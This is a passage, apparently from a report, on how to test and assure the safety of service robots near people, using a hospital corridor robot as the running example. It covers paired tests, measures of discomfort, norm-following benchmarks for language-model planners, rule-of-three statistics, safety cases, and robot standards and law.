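Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the robot's camera is dirty on one journey in 20, and the robot gets 2% of its decisions wrong on those journeys and none wrong on the others. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but 95% of journeys have no errors and the rest have about 20 each. An average accuracy of 99.9% over 1,000 decisions is compatible with any share of error-free journeys from 0 to 99.9%. Every journey might contain exactly one error, or the robot might get every decision wrong on one journey in 1,000 and none wrong on the rest. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of whole journeys.

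Errors can also cause later errors. In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues describe robots that appear competent at each step while hidden risk builds up. A robot might misidentify an object at the start, with no visible effect until it handles that object. Testers who reset the robot to a correct position before each step will miss these delayed effects, as well as any ability the robot has to recover from its errors. If the robot notices and corrects 95% of its errors before they matter, the share of journeys without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 95%.

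An interaction can cause harm even when no single step contains an error. Tsai and colleagues imagine their household robot, Tony, moving a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, so a collision check passes, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. Even if Tony notices the cord and postpones the job, another task may interrupt, and Tony may later rely on an outdated approval. The planner, monitor and controller can all work as designed while using the same outdated information about the table. Tsai and colleagues recommend that testers choose one protection, such as keeping the pitcher upright, and follow it from the request to the physical outcome.

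### What each kind of test misses

Testing a whole encounter requires people, or something that stands in for them. Each option leaves something out:

| Test | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings of people | Compares software versions on the same real behaviour | How people would react to the new software |
| Simulated people | Runs thousands of encounters, including dangerous ones | Reactions that nobody programmed |
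| Laboratory study | Stages rare events and measures them closely | Frail people, bystanders and habits that take weeks to form |
| Field trial | Exposes behaviour that nobody planned for | Rare harms, and comparisons that need tight control |

People in a recording cannot react to what new software does. Suppose a hospital recorded a patient walking steadily past a robot that had slowed down early. If the recording is replayed with software that moves the robot faster, she still walks steadily, although a real patient might have lurched out of the way. Replay can also make software look worse than it is. If the robot turns across her path, the recorded patient walks straight into it, though a real patient would probably have stopped. The recording is fully reliable only until the new software first acts differently from the old. Yang and colleagues limited this problem in their crossing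 game by replaying only two seconds at a time.

Simulated people can react only in the ways their programmers chose. If developers train and test a robot with the same simulated pedestrians, it may learn little more than how those simulated pedestrians behave. Testers can use a different simulator for the final test and check its predictions against real encounters, for example by comparing how much room simulated and real patients leave the robot.

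In a laboratory, testers can have an actor stop halfway past the robot as often as they like. But volunteers know they are in a study, probably assume the robot is safe, and are usually fit enough to get out of its way. Testers also cannot ethically startle frail patients to see whether they fall.

Field trials can show that designers misunderstood what counts as one interaction. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee-making robot arm that talked to customers in a university building for 12 days. It received 148 orders from 108 people. The software treated each order as a conversation with one customer, but people came in groups, ordered one after another and returned on other days. Forty orders were return visits. The robot was supposed to recognise returning customers by the email addresses they typed, but these were so unreliable that the researchers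 had to identify people from video afterwards. In one of its two conversation modes, the robot answered anything it heard while a face was visible, even though it could not tell who had spoken.

A robot that mixes up customers in a café does little harm, but a home robot with the same fault could mistake a visitor's "yes" for permission from a resident who had banned filming. Pineda and colleagues conclude that such a robot must determine who is present, which history belongs to whom, where an interaction begins and ends, and whether its record matches what is happening. A laboratory study with one volunteer at a time would probably not have exposed these needs. Testers also have little control in the field. In this trial, the researchers had planned to study whether the robot's style of conversation affected donations, but too few people donated.

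### Paired tests

After a field trial reveals a problem, testers need to check whether a new version fixes it. They can use a paired test, which keeps the final scene the same and changes only its history or a relation that is hard to see. In the washable-paint test, for example, the cloth always looks the same but has not always been properly cleaned.

For the lamp, Tsai and colleagues propose changing only the route of the cord while keeping the request and the positions of the objects fixed. Testers check whether the robot changes its plan and whether the pitcher moves. If the robot cannot see where the cord goes, it should look from another angle or ask the user. In another proposed test, Tony carries an empty container and then a full one, and a padded obstacle moves into its path. Testers first find the latest moment when Tony can still stop safely with each load, then let Tony choose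 when to act.

A robot that ignores cords will pass an ordinary test whenever the cord happens to be free. If two runs differ only in the cord, the robot has to respond to the cord to pass both.

Here is a paired test for the corridor. In the final scene, the robot is standing on the door side and an actor with a walking frame is standing opposite it, at the handrail. The way ahead is clear. Four different histories lead to this scene:

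| What happened before | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| She was walking past the robot and stopped for breath | Keep waiting |
| The same, but a linen trolley then hid her for three seconds | Keep waiting |
| She was reading a noticeboard when the robot arrived, and waved it on | Move off slowly |
| The same, but the robot had braked sharply in front of her five minutes earlier | Pause for longer, then move off slowly |

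The second history tests whether the robot remembers an unfinished pass when it loses sight of the patient. The third is necessary because a robot that never moves would succeed in the first two. The fourth tests whether the robot takes into account that it has frightened the patient.

The actor should stand on floor marks in a rehearsed pose, and the testers should compare the robot's camera images to confirm that the final scenes match. The testers should run the histories in random order. Someone who has seen only the final scene should judge the robot's response from overhead video, so that the history does not influence the judgement.

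The same corridor can test how the robot handles a partly hidden connection between a person and a piece of equipment. An actor sits on one side, and an oxygen cylinder stands on the other. In half the runs, a dummy tube runs across the floor between them, mostly hidden behind a parked trolley. In the other half, the tube lies coiled in the actor's lap. The robot should check where the tube goes before driving between them.

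With 30 runs of each history, the testers can see whether the robot responds to what happened earlier, but 30 runs are too few to show that its mistakes are rare. A robot that waits correctly in all 30 might still set off too early in about one run in ten.

### Measuring discomfort

Overhead video can show whether the robot touched the frame, but it is harder to tell whether the robot made the patient uncomfortable. Testers can ask her, let her choose a distance, watch where she walks or measure her body's responses.

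A questionnaire might ask a patient to mark a point between "anxious" and "relaxed" after the robot has passed. This is the most direct measure, but patients who depend on the hospital's staff may be too polite to complain. A questionnaire also reaches only those who stay to answer. RoboCafé asked customers for a rating out of five after their order, which left out passers-by whom the robot had bothered.

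To measure chosen distance, testers have the robot approach slowly until the person tells it to stop. Designers can use the measured distance directly. However, people have more control in the test than they would in the corridor, because they can stop the robot with a word, so they may let it come closer than they would accept there.

Testers can measure how people react to a robot without questioning them. Cameras record where people walk when the robot is present and when it is absent, and testers compare how early and how far they move aside. This suits pavements, where most people will not stop for a questionnaire. But some people move aside out of courtesy, and the data will not show the fear of a patient who is too unsteady to move.

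Bodily signs such as heart rate, sweating and gaze can capture a brief fright that a patient has forgotten by the time she answers a questionnaire. Walking also raises heart rate, so testers need to compare each person's readings with those from the same walk without a robot. The output of software that classifies facial expressions is harder to interpret. RoboCafé's software assigned each customer one of seven expressions, but a customer might have frowned because of the coffee rather than the robot.

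These measures can disagree. The robot HERB's early signals helped people work out its goal sooner but did not make them feel safer. A tester who had measured only how quickly people worked out the goal would have reported an improvement in comfort that did not happen. If patients leave a robot less room each week but their heart rates still rise when it approaches, they may have given up avoiding it without becoming comfortable. Testers should therefore collect at least two measures from the same encounters and decide beforehand which results would count as a failure. Averaging the measures into one score would hide any disagreement between them.

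People also differ in how much space they want. *EgoNormia* notes that acceptable personal space depends on cultural and situational expectations, so a distance that volunteers chose in one country may not suit patients in another. An average can mislead even within one ward. Suppose half the patients are content with a gap of 0.5 m and the other half want 1.3 m. A robot that keeps the average distance, 0.9 m, will make the second half uncomfortable. The corridor leaves at most 1.2 m between the robot and a walking frame, so no path would satisfy these patients, and the robot would have to wait somewhere wider until they had passed.

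### From recognising norms to following them

Testers can check knowledge of norms more cheaply, without a robot. Models do well when simply asked whether a norm applies or whether someone has broken it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on only five norms and found it 98.75% accurate on situations described in text and 92.5% accurate on images.

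Choosing between conflicting norms is harder. *EgoNormia* has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a person is stuck in mud. The model can choose to step in and help, keep its distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or stand on dry ground and act as an anchor. Acting as an anchor is correct because it is both helpful and safe. The model must also choose the best reason for its choice.

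The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both parts right 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. On 200 questions that five people had checked, the best score was 64.7%. More than 70% of the errors were mistakes in reasoning about norms, and less than 25% came from misperceiving the scene. In an earlier version of the study, models struggled most with making their intentions clear, as the corridor robot must when it shows which side it will take. These scores are from 2025 and include no current model, so they are poor evidence of what a robot built today would do.

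*EgoGapBench* (2026) added another wrong answer to 543 of these questions. In one version it was an action from an unrelated video, and in the other an action visible in the same video. Accuracy was much lower with the action from the same video, at 42.4% instead of 57.5% in one set of results and 32.4% instead of 62.6% in another. The models apparently confused what was happening in the scene with what they themselves should do. A robot with this fault might see a nurse move a patient's frame and do the same.

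A robot also has to notice unprompted that a norm applies. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested this with 550 simulated scenes in which a planner could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. For example, it could cross a road directly or use the crossing. The scene and goal stayed the same while the researchers changed only the hint in the prompt. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

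| Hint | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The general category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 of 1,650 trials. Compliance with the rule to avoid private rooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3% when the prompt stated the rule.

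Adding general rules to the prompt hardly helped. With five norms retrieved from a large database, Gemini 3 Pro followed the relevant norm 24.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% without them. Describing the relevant objects without stating any norm raised this to 67.1%. The model had apparently learned much of what it needed but often failed to apply it without that description. For the corridor robot, having perception software report "patient holding the rail" may therefore help more than a longer list of rules. Zhao and colleagues caution that their scenes are synthetic and short, and that their norms are not universal.

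Some norms exist only in one place, so a model cannot have learned them in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home with unwritten rules about when and how people may change the television channel. To test whether models can learn such rules, it uses 50 arbitrary, invented norms, such as leaving by a particular exit or queuing in a zigzag. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated community where anyone who breaks the norm immediately receives a visible red cross.

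Claude Opus 5 completed its task without violating a norm in 55.3% of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score to 90.7%. People scored 88.0%, but this figure uses the best human performance on each norm, so it overstates how well people typically do.

The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a false belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and dropped it only after being penalised itself. A care robot that learned this way would have to upset residents before it learned not to, and many residents' objections would be less clear than a red cross. Models released since then may learn better. But scores were much higher when the norm was stated, which is a good reason for staff to tell a robot the local rules before it starts work.

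### Plans that succeed dangerously

A planner has to consider more than norms. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models identify dangers in general when planning a robot's actions. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves the knife within the child's reach. The safe plan is to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer.

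The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 such tasks. Each describes the robot's actions in a formal language, along with facts such as whether a child is near the table. The model receives these facts but not the rule that makes an action dangerous. A separate program then steps through the model's plan and adds to a danger counter whenever the robot takes a dangerous action. A plan is safe if it achieves the goal and the counter stays at zero. The same plan therefore always gets the same verdict, which is not true of benchmarks that use another model as the judge.

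The researchers measured how often a model's plan achieved the goal, which they call feasibility (F), and how often it avoided danger whether or not it would work, which they call safety intention (SI). The rate of plans that are both workable and safe is close to the product of the two:

S ≈ F × SI

The last column below is that product, calculated from their scores:

| Model | Workable plans (F) | Avoided danger (SI) | Both (approximate) |
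|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking version | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% |

In the last column, the larger Llama model looks more than 100 times as safe as the smaller one, but most of the gain came from writing plans that work. Its safety intention was only about 11 percentage points higher. A developer who reports only the share of tasks a robot completed safely could mistake better planning for greater caution.

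Violations of privacy and social norms were harder for models to avoid than physical dangers. These violations were the danger in 15.7% of the tasks where every model avoided it, but in 42.5% of those where none did. Adding actions that had no bearing on the task, of which a real ward has many, lowered the average rate of safe, workable plans by 18.6 percentage points.

These scores come from 1,044 tasks that were difficult for other models, so they overstate how often a planner would be dangerous in ordinary work. The scores for proprietary models also reflect the versions available in November 2025. Using a different test, Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in some newer models between reaching a goal and reaching it acceptably. An assessor should run such a benchmark on the exact model in the robot, because a score from another model or an earlier version could be too high or too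 low.

### Tests of long tasks

DESPITE's typical task takes about five actions, but real household jobs can take thousands of small movements. Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests whether simulated robots can complete such jobs, which may involve searching several rooms and handling many objects. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, scored 26% across 50 tasks. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains that this score gives partial credit for each part of the goal a robot achieves, so it isn't the percentage of tasks the robot finished.

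The 26% result is a year old, so it doesn't establish the limit of current robots. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and scheduled the announcement of winners for 4 November.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's new rules are useful for safety tests too. According to Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Updates* (2026), teams must submit one run of each task and may not pick the best of several. With five attempts, a robot that fails half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The organisers also test the top entries on hidden versions of the tasks, so teams cannot tune their robots to those versions.

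The longest task allows roughly 39,000 steps, or about 10.85 hours at one second per step. If errors were independent and the robot could not correct them, an average of one error per 39,000 steps would leave 37% of full-length runs free of errors.

The challenge measures whether the house ends up in the right state. A robot could carry a knife past a child while working and still get full marks. To find such dangers, testers must check whether the robot follows the rules throughout the task, as SafeManip does.

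### How many clean encounters are enough

Eventually a hospital will want to know how often the robot harms someone. Suppose it has had n independent encounters without harm. If the true chance of harm in each is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It gives these upper bounds:

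| Encounters without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 148 | about 1 in 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if none of RoboCafé's 148 orders had led to harm, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 2%. Showing that the corridor robot's rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without harm, or 300 days at 100 a day. If one encounter causes harm, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

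Even a good robot can fail this test. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000 encounters, it still has a 26% chance of harming someone during 30,000 encounters. The developer must therefore fix the number of encounters in advance. Otherwise, the developer could keep restarting the count after each injury until the robot completed a run without one.

The encounters must also be independent and represent the people the robot will meet. If 300 patients account for all 30,000 encounters, the trial provides much less evidence about a new patient than the same number of independent encounters would. If only 2% of the encounters, or 600, involve someone with a walking frame, the upper bound on the injury rate for people with walking frames is 1 in 200. A record can also look clean because injuries were missed, for example when a patient falls ten minutes after twisting to avoid the robot.

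Staged tests can reduce the number of encounters needed to assess a known hazard. Suppose recordings from the ward show that a patient pauses for breath beside the robot in one pass out of 100. If actors stage 300 such pauses without a harmful response from the robot, the rate of harm per pause is probably below 1 in 100. Harm from this cause is then below about 1 in 10,000 passes, which would otherwise take 30,000 ordinary passes to show. This works only if the actors behave like real patients and the estimate of one pause in 100 is accurate. Staged tests also do not measure the risk from hazards that nobody has listed.

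A software update can invalidate the count of encounters without incident, because those encounters tested the old version. For example, an update that makes the robot better at recognising trolleys may also make it slower to recognise a patient behind one.

Replaying the recorded encounters through the new software can sometimes show that they still count as evidence. If the new software would have issued exactly the same commands in all 30,000, the people would have reacted in the same way, and the evidence still holds provided the developer did not tune the update on those recordings. If the commands differ in 500 encounters, nobody knows how those 500 would have ended. They make up 1.7% of the total, far more than the 0.01% the hospital wants to rule out, so the developer has to test such encounters again with people who can react. Changes to a large learned model are likely to alter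 at least some commands in many more than 500 encounters.

Frequent updates may therefore make the target unreachable. Ten robots with 100 encounters a day each would collect 7,000 in a week, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 2,300. If weekly updates changed how the robots move, no version would reach 30,000 encounters. Driverless-car companies can estimate crash rates over millions of miles, but few hospitals have enough robots to do anything similar. The hospital could ask the developer to change the driving software no more than once a month and to release other updates separately. It should still install a repair for a known danger immediately, even though this restarts the count.

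## Building the safety case and meeting standards and law

A developer writes a safety case for the hospital, insurer or regulator deciding whether a robot may work on a ward. Even thirty thousand encounters without harm are weak evidence unless the safety case explains why they represent the ward, which software version they tested and what else must be true for the result to apply there.

### The parts of a safety case

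A safety case begins with a claim, which is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence, such as a test report or a proof, supports the claim, and the argument explains why it does. Assumptions are conditions that the argument takes for granted. A good case also records doubts, meaning reasons why the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound, along with the developer's answers. Here is an invented example for the corridor robot:

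| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot begins to stop while a patient is at least 3.5 m away |
| Evidence | It did so in all 300 staged approaches |
| Argument | The actors used the same frames, clothing and routes as patients on the ward |
| Assumption | Patients with frames walk at no more than 0.5 m/s |
| Doubt | Some patients may walk faster and need more room |
| Answer | Staff timed 60 patients, the fastest walked at 0.7 m/s, and the developer raised the distance to 4.5 m |

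The answer is inconclusive because only 60 patients were timed, and as many as one in 20 patients could still move faster than 0.7 m/s. The 300 staged approaches are also out of date, because the robot began to stop a metre later in those tests than it does now.

Engineers often draw the whole structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows for claims, evidence and assumptions. They also reuse argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, warn that reuse can be dangerous if the pattern does not suit the new application. A pattern written for a warehouse robot, for instance, might assume that everyone nearby can step aside.

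The main claim of a safety case needs as much care as the details. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define the safety of autonomous systems as satisfying a set of constraints. Sufficiently low risk is typically one constraint, and others can cover legal and ethical issues. On this view, a low injury rate would not make up for a delivery robot regularly forcing patients off the handrail. A safety case that reported only injuries could omit this problem, so norms need a separate branch.

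### A safety case for the corridor robot

This outline puts norms, foresight and the safe fallback in separate branches:

```
The robot is safe enough to make deliveries on this ward
(daytime, one robot, dry floor, no beds parked in the corridor)
|
|-- NORMS: it gives way to patients and leaves them the rail
|     |-- 1. Patients and staff agreed the rules, which do not conflict
|     |-- 2. It recognises when each rule applies
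|     `-- 3. It keeps each rule in force until the pass is over
|
|-- FORESIGHT: it detects a bad pass early enough to avoid it
|     |-- 4. It predicts at least five seconds ahead
|     |-- 5. Its plans are safe even if patients do not move aside
|     `-- 6. Its predictions still fit after months of use
|
`-- FALLBACK: it can always stop or wait without causing harm
      |-- 7. It can stop in time with every load it carries
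      |-- 8. It enters a narrow stretch only if it can get out
      `-- 9. It can stop even when its planner fails
```

Suppose the developer has done most of the work that a careful hospital would expect. The evidence might still have these gaps:

| Branch | Evidence so far | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | A solver found no conflicts, and the robot waited correctly in 30 staged pauses | How often its software fails to notice a hand on the rail, and what patients who never complain think of the rules |
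| Foresight | Replayed encounters showed that five seconds was long enough | How frail patients react to this robot, and how anyone behaves after three months with it |
| Fallback | The robot stopped within 1 m when empty and 2 m with soup | Stopping distances with worn wheels, and how often the stopping system itself fails |

The developer can fill some of these gaps before the robot starts work, for example by testing worn wheels, but nobody can collect three months of evidence about patients in advance. The developer should therefore narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The hospital might approve the robot for eight weeks, for example, and renew the approval only if patients still leave it enough room.

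Doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the nine numbered claims, and the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all nine are true is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

The doubts about the three branches may not be independent, because the branches can share a weakness. If the camera software mistakes a patient for a trolley, all three can fail at once, so the case effectively has only one protection. A simple distance sensor that stops the robot for any object would make the fallback branch less dependent on the camera.

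### York's method for whole systems

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage method for building safety cases. Developers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, specify safe behaviour, derive detailed requirements, justify the design, manage possible failures, plan for conditions outside the intended ones, and verify the result. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and evidence for it.

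The first stage depends on choosing the right level of detail. A description of an office that lists "doors" would be too coarse for a robot with lidar, because lidar may not detect a translucent door. Likewise, "people" is too coarse where children and adults face different dangers. On the ward, "patients" would have to be split into groups such as those with walking frames, those in wheelchairs and those attached to drip stands. But too many categories make the analysis unmanageable.

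To find hazardous scenarios, analysts take each decision the robot makes and compare what is true with what its software believes. Applied to the patient who pauses beside the robot, the method gives:

| What is true | What the software believes | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is resting | She is resting | Wait | Safe, unless the robot blocks someone else |
| She is resting | She has finished passing | Set off | It may startle her or catch the frame |
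| She has finished passing | She is resting | Wait | It may obstruct the corridor |
| She has finished passing | She has finished passing | Set off | Safe |

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds an object in its path, and they mark even "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard.

Analysts must also state where each scenario starts and ends, and these limits can leave long interactions out of the safety case. If a scenario ends when the robot has passed the patient, nobody will examine where it parks or whether she needs that stretch of rail ten minutes later. An assessor should therefore look for scenarios that span several tasks.

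The guidance recommends writing requirements in fixed sentence forms built on words such as "when" and "while". If the developer defines a suitable state, these forms can express a rule that still applies after its signal has ended, such as "While a pass is unfinished, the robot shall wait." The forms remove ambiguity but cannot make a requirement appropriate. In one of the guidance's examples, a moving robot must sound a warning whenever a person is present, which would be a poor rule for a hospital ward where patients are sleeping.

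Hawkins and colleagues leave legal and ethical questions to other guidance and assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". They also stop at deployment and do not cover groups of robots working together. A developer could follow all eight stages and still have no justification for the norms themselves. PRAISE, a York method for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, could help provide one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it among recent assurance methods.

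### York's method for learned components

A companion method, AMLAS, covers components built with machine learning. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The second stage turns a requirement on the whole robot into one that engineers can test on the learned component.

For example, suppose the corridor robot still uses the 3.5 m limit, and its software needs a second to confirm what it has detected and choose a response. The gap between the robot and the patient shrinks by 1.5 m in that time, so the detector must recognise her by the time she is 5 m away. The data then has to include patients at 5 m, in dim light, in hospital gowns and half hidden by trolleys. In the fifth stage, testers check the detector on images not used in its training.

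High accuracy is not enough to show that a component is safe, because the harm from an error depends on how the rest of the system uses the component's output. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that correctly identifies a sign but misjudges its location. The car brakes on the main carriageway, although the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway.

AMLAS suits a patient detector well but is a poor fit for a foundation model that plans the robot's actions. Its creators designed it for models trained on a fixed set of labelled examples and were not primarily concerned with generative AI. Other researchers are extending the approach. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.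 *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* offers templates for cars that use vision-language-action models. These templates help developers organise the argument, but they cannot provide evidence that such a model will behave well in a situation unlike its training.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A person who has to argue that a robot is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among four published criticisms of safety cases. The others are that developers get little guidance on building a sound argument, that the method depends on a good regulatory culture, and that it handles uncertainty badly.

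In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that they treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger.

Supporters of safety cases usually reply that bias affects any decision to approve a system, and that a written argument at least lets outsiders find the weak step. As safeguards, Hawkins and colleagues mark points in the argument where the developer must separately justify confidence, for example in the completeness of the hazard list, and suggest an independent review of that list. Developers can also set the pass mark before a test, or pay a second team to try to show that the robot is unsafe.

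These replies are reasonable, but formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod inquiry also criticised the company that had acted as independent adviser. If the corridor robot's developer answered all 40 recorded doubts without changing a speed, a rule or a claim, the reviewers probably did not look hard enough.

### What the standards cover

Meeting a standard can supply evidence for a safety case, but each robot standard covers only some robots and some hazards:

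| Standard | Covers | Main gap for encounters with people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, and service robots more broadly in the revision | Crowds, social norms and bystanders |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Places open to the public |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Robots that must actively keep their balance | Not expected until 2028 |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and other autonomous products | Sets no pass mark for driving behaviour |

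ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits robots in homes and public buildings. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision extends to personal and professional service robots and addresses physical contact between robots and people. By June 2026, the revision was a final draft awaiting approval. BSI, the British standards body, says the market has grown and split into many types of robot since 2014, each with its own hazards.

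*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) argues that the 2014 edition overlooks hazards in public spaces and gives too little attention to moving through crowds, social norms and bystanders who never chose to use the robot. The criticism applies to the corridor, where a robot could stay within force and speed limits while repeatedly pushing patients away from the rail. The paper predates the revision, so an assessor should check the final text before repeating the criticism.

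The revision does not cover industrial or medical applications. The 2024 draft also had no requirements for taking part in road traffic or carrying people, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024). A pavement robot takes part in traffic whenever it crosses a street, which is probably the most dangerous part of its journey.

ISO 10218 applies only in industrial environments. A separate ISO working draft, on requirements common to industrial and service robots, defines these as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. This is much of the reason ISO 10218 does not address norms. A factory can train everyone who comes near a robot and mark where they may walk, but a hospital cannot train visitors before they encounter one.

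An ISO panel is working on the consequences of humanoids losing their balance, and Mint reports that publication is due by mid-2028. Meanwhile, makers are choosing their own solutions. The founder of Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. That would reduce the area in which it could crush someone, but a patient holding its arm would still be inside that area. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards lag behind the technology and that most research focuses on physical safety.

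UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers the whole life of the system. The case can include arguments about how a robot follows norms or behaves over months of interaction with people. But a developer can also make a weak argument, and whether anyone catches it depends on who reviews it. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that the lack of established standards for autonomous robots complicates regulatory approval.

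### The law in December 2026

In the EU, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new robots until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it. The new requirements come closer to covering social norms than most standards do. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, they must, where relevant, design it to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators. However, operators are only the people who run, move or maintain the machine, so the requirement to communicate planned actions does not cover a patient in a hospital corridor, who most needs to know which way the robot will go.

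If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the revision of ISO 13482 under both the old directive and the new regulation. Even if the EU cites the revision, the presumption will not cover anything the standard leaves out.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

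Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanoid robots in the operating room* that whether a hospital robot is legally high-risk depends on its intended use, not its shape. They expect a humanoid that only cleans or does similar non-clinical work to fall outside the high-risk category, and one that handles sterile instruments to fall inside it. But the corridor robot encounters frail patients all day even though its task is non-clinical, so a hospital should not treat a low legal classification as evidence of low risk.

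The United States divides responsibility by product and place. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates robots that count as medical devices, and has already asked makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most household products. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect their employees from recognised serious hazards. That duty covers a hospital's nurses but not its patients, who would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability.

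Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people they do not employ, as far as is reasonably practicable, so a hospital has duties to patients and visitors as well as staff. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for self-driving cars to be authorised before use, with safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard could be hard to apply, as the dispute over the Santa Monica collision shows. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

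### Staged permission in operating rooms

A hospital can also limit the risk by expanding a robot's permitted tasks in stages. Kernbach and colleagues propose this for humanoids in operating rooms. A robot would first pass laboratory tests and rehearsals in a realistic operating room without a patient. In stage 1, it would clean and help prepare the room between operations. In stage 2, it would take on some of a nurse's work during surgery, such as fetching supplies or handing over instruments. It would not perform high-risk surgical actions until it had passed every earlier stage.

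The order is sensible, but the proposal leaves open the hardest decision, which is what safety thresholds the robot must meet before it advances. The figures that Kernbach and colleagues cite from robotics research measure task completion, such as an improvement in placing objects correctly from 32% to 71%. A hospital would also need a limit on harm. By the rule of three, a robot would have to prepare about 3,000 rooms without contaminating any to show that it contaminates fewer than one in 1,000.

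They also suggest that homes and care for older people could provide experience with lower stakes. The stakes may be lower for sterility, but a robot that loses its balance could injure a frail resident as badly as it could injure a surgeon, and fewer people may be there to help. They say that early deployment may favour a wheeled robot over a two-legged one where the wheeled robot can do the job.

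Permission should depend on who controls the robot as well as on the task. The American College of Surgeons reported in July 2026 that humanoids had helped remove gallbladders. In one operation a robot worked beside a human surgeon, and in another a remote surgeon controlled two robots. The operations were slower than standard robotic surgery, and the robots occasionally needed recalibration. These operations show that a humanoid's hands can handle surgical instruments under human control, but not that its software could decide what to do.

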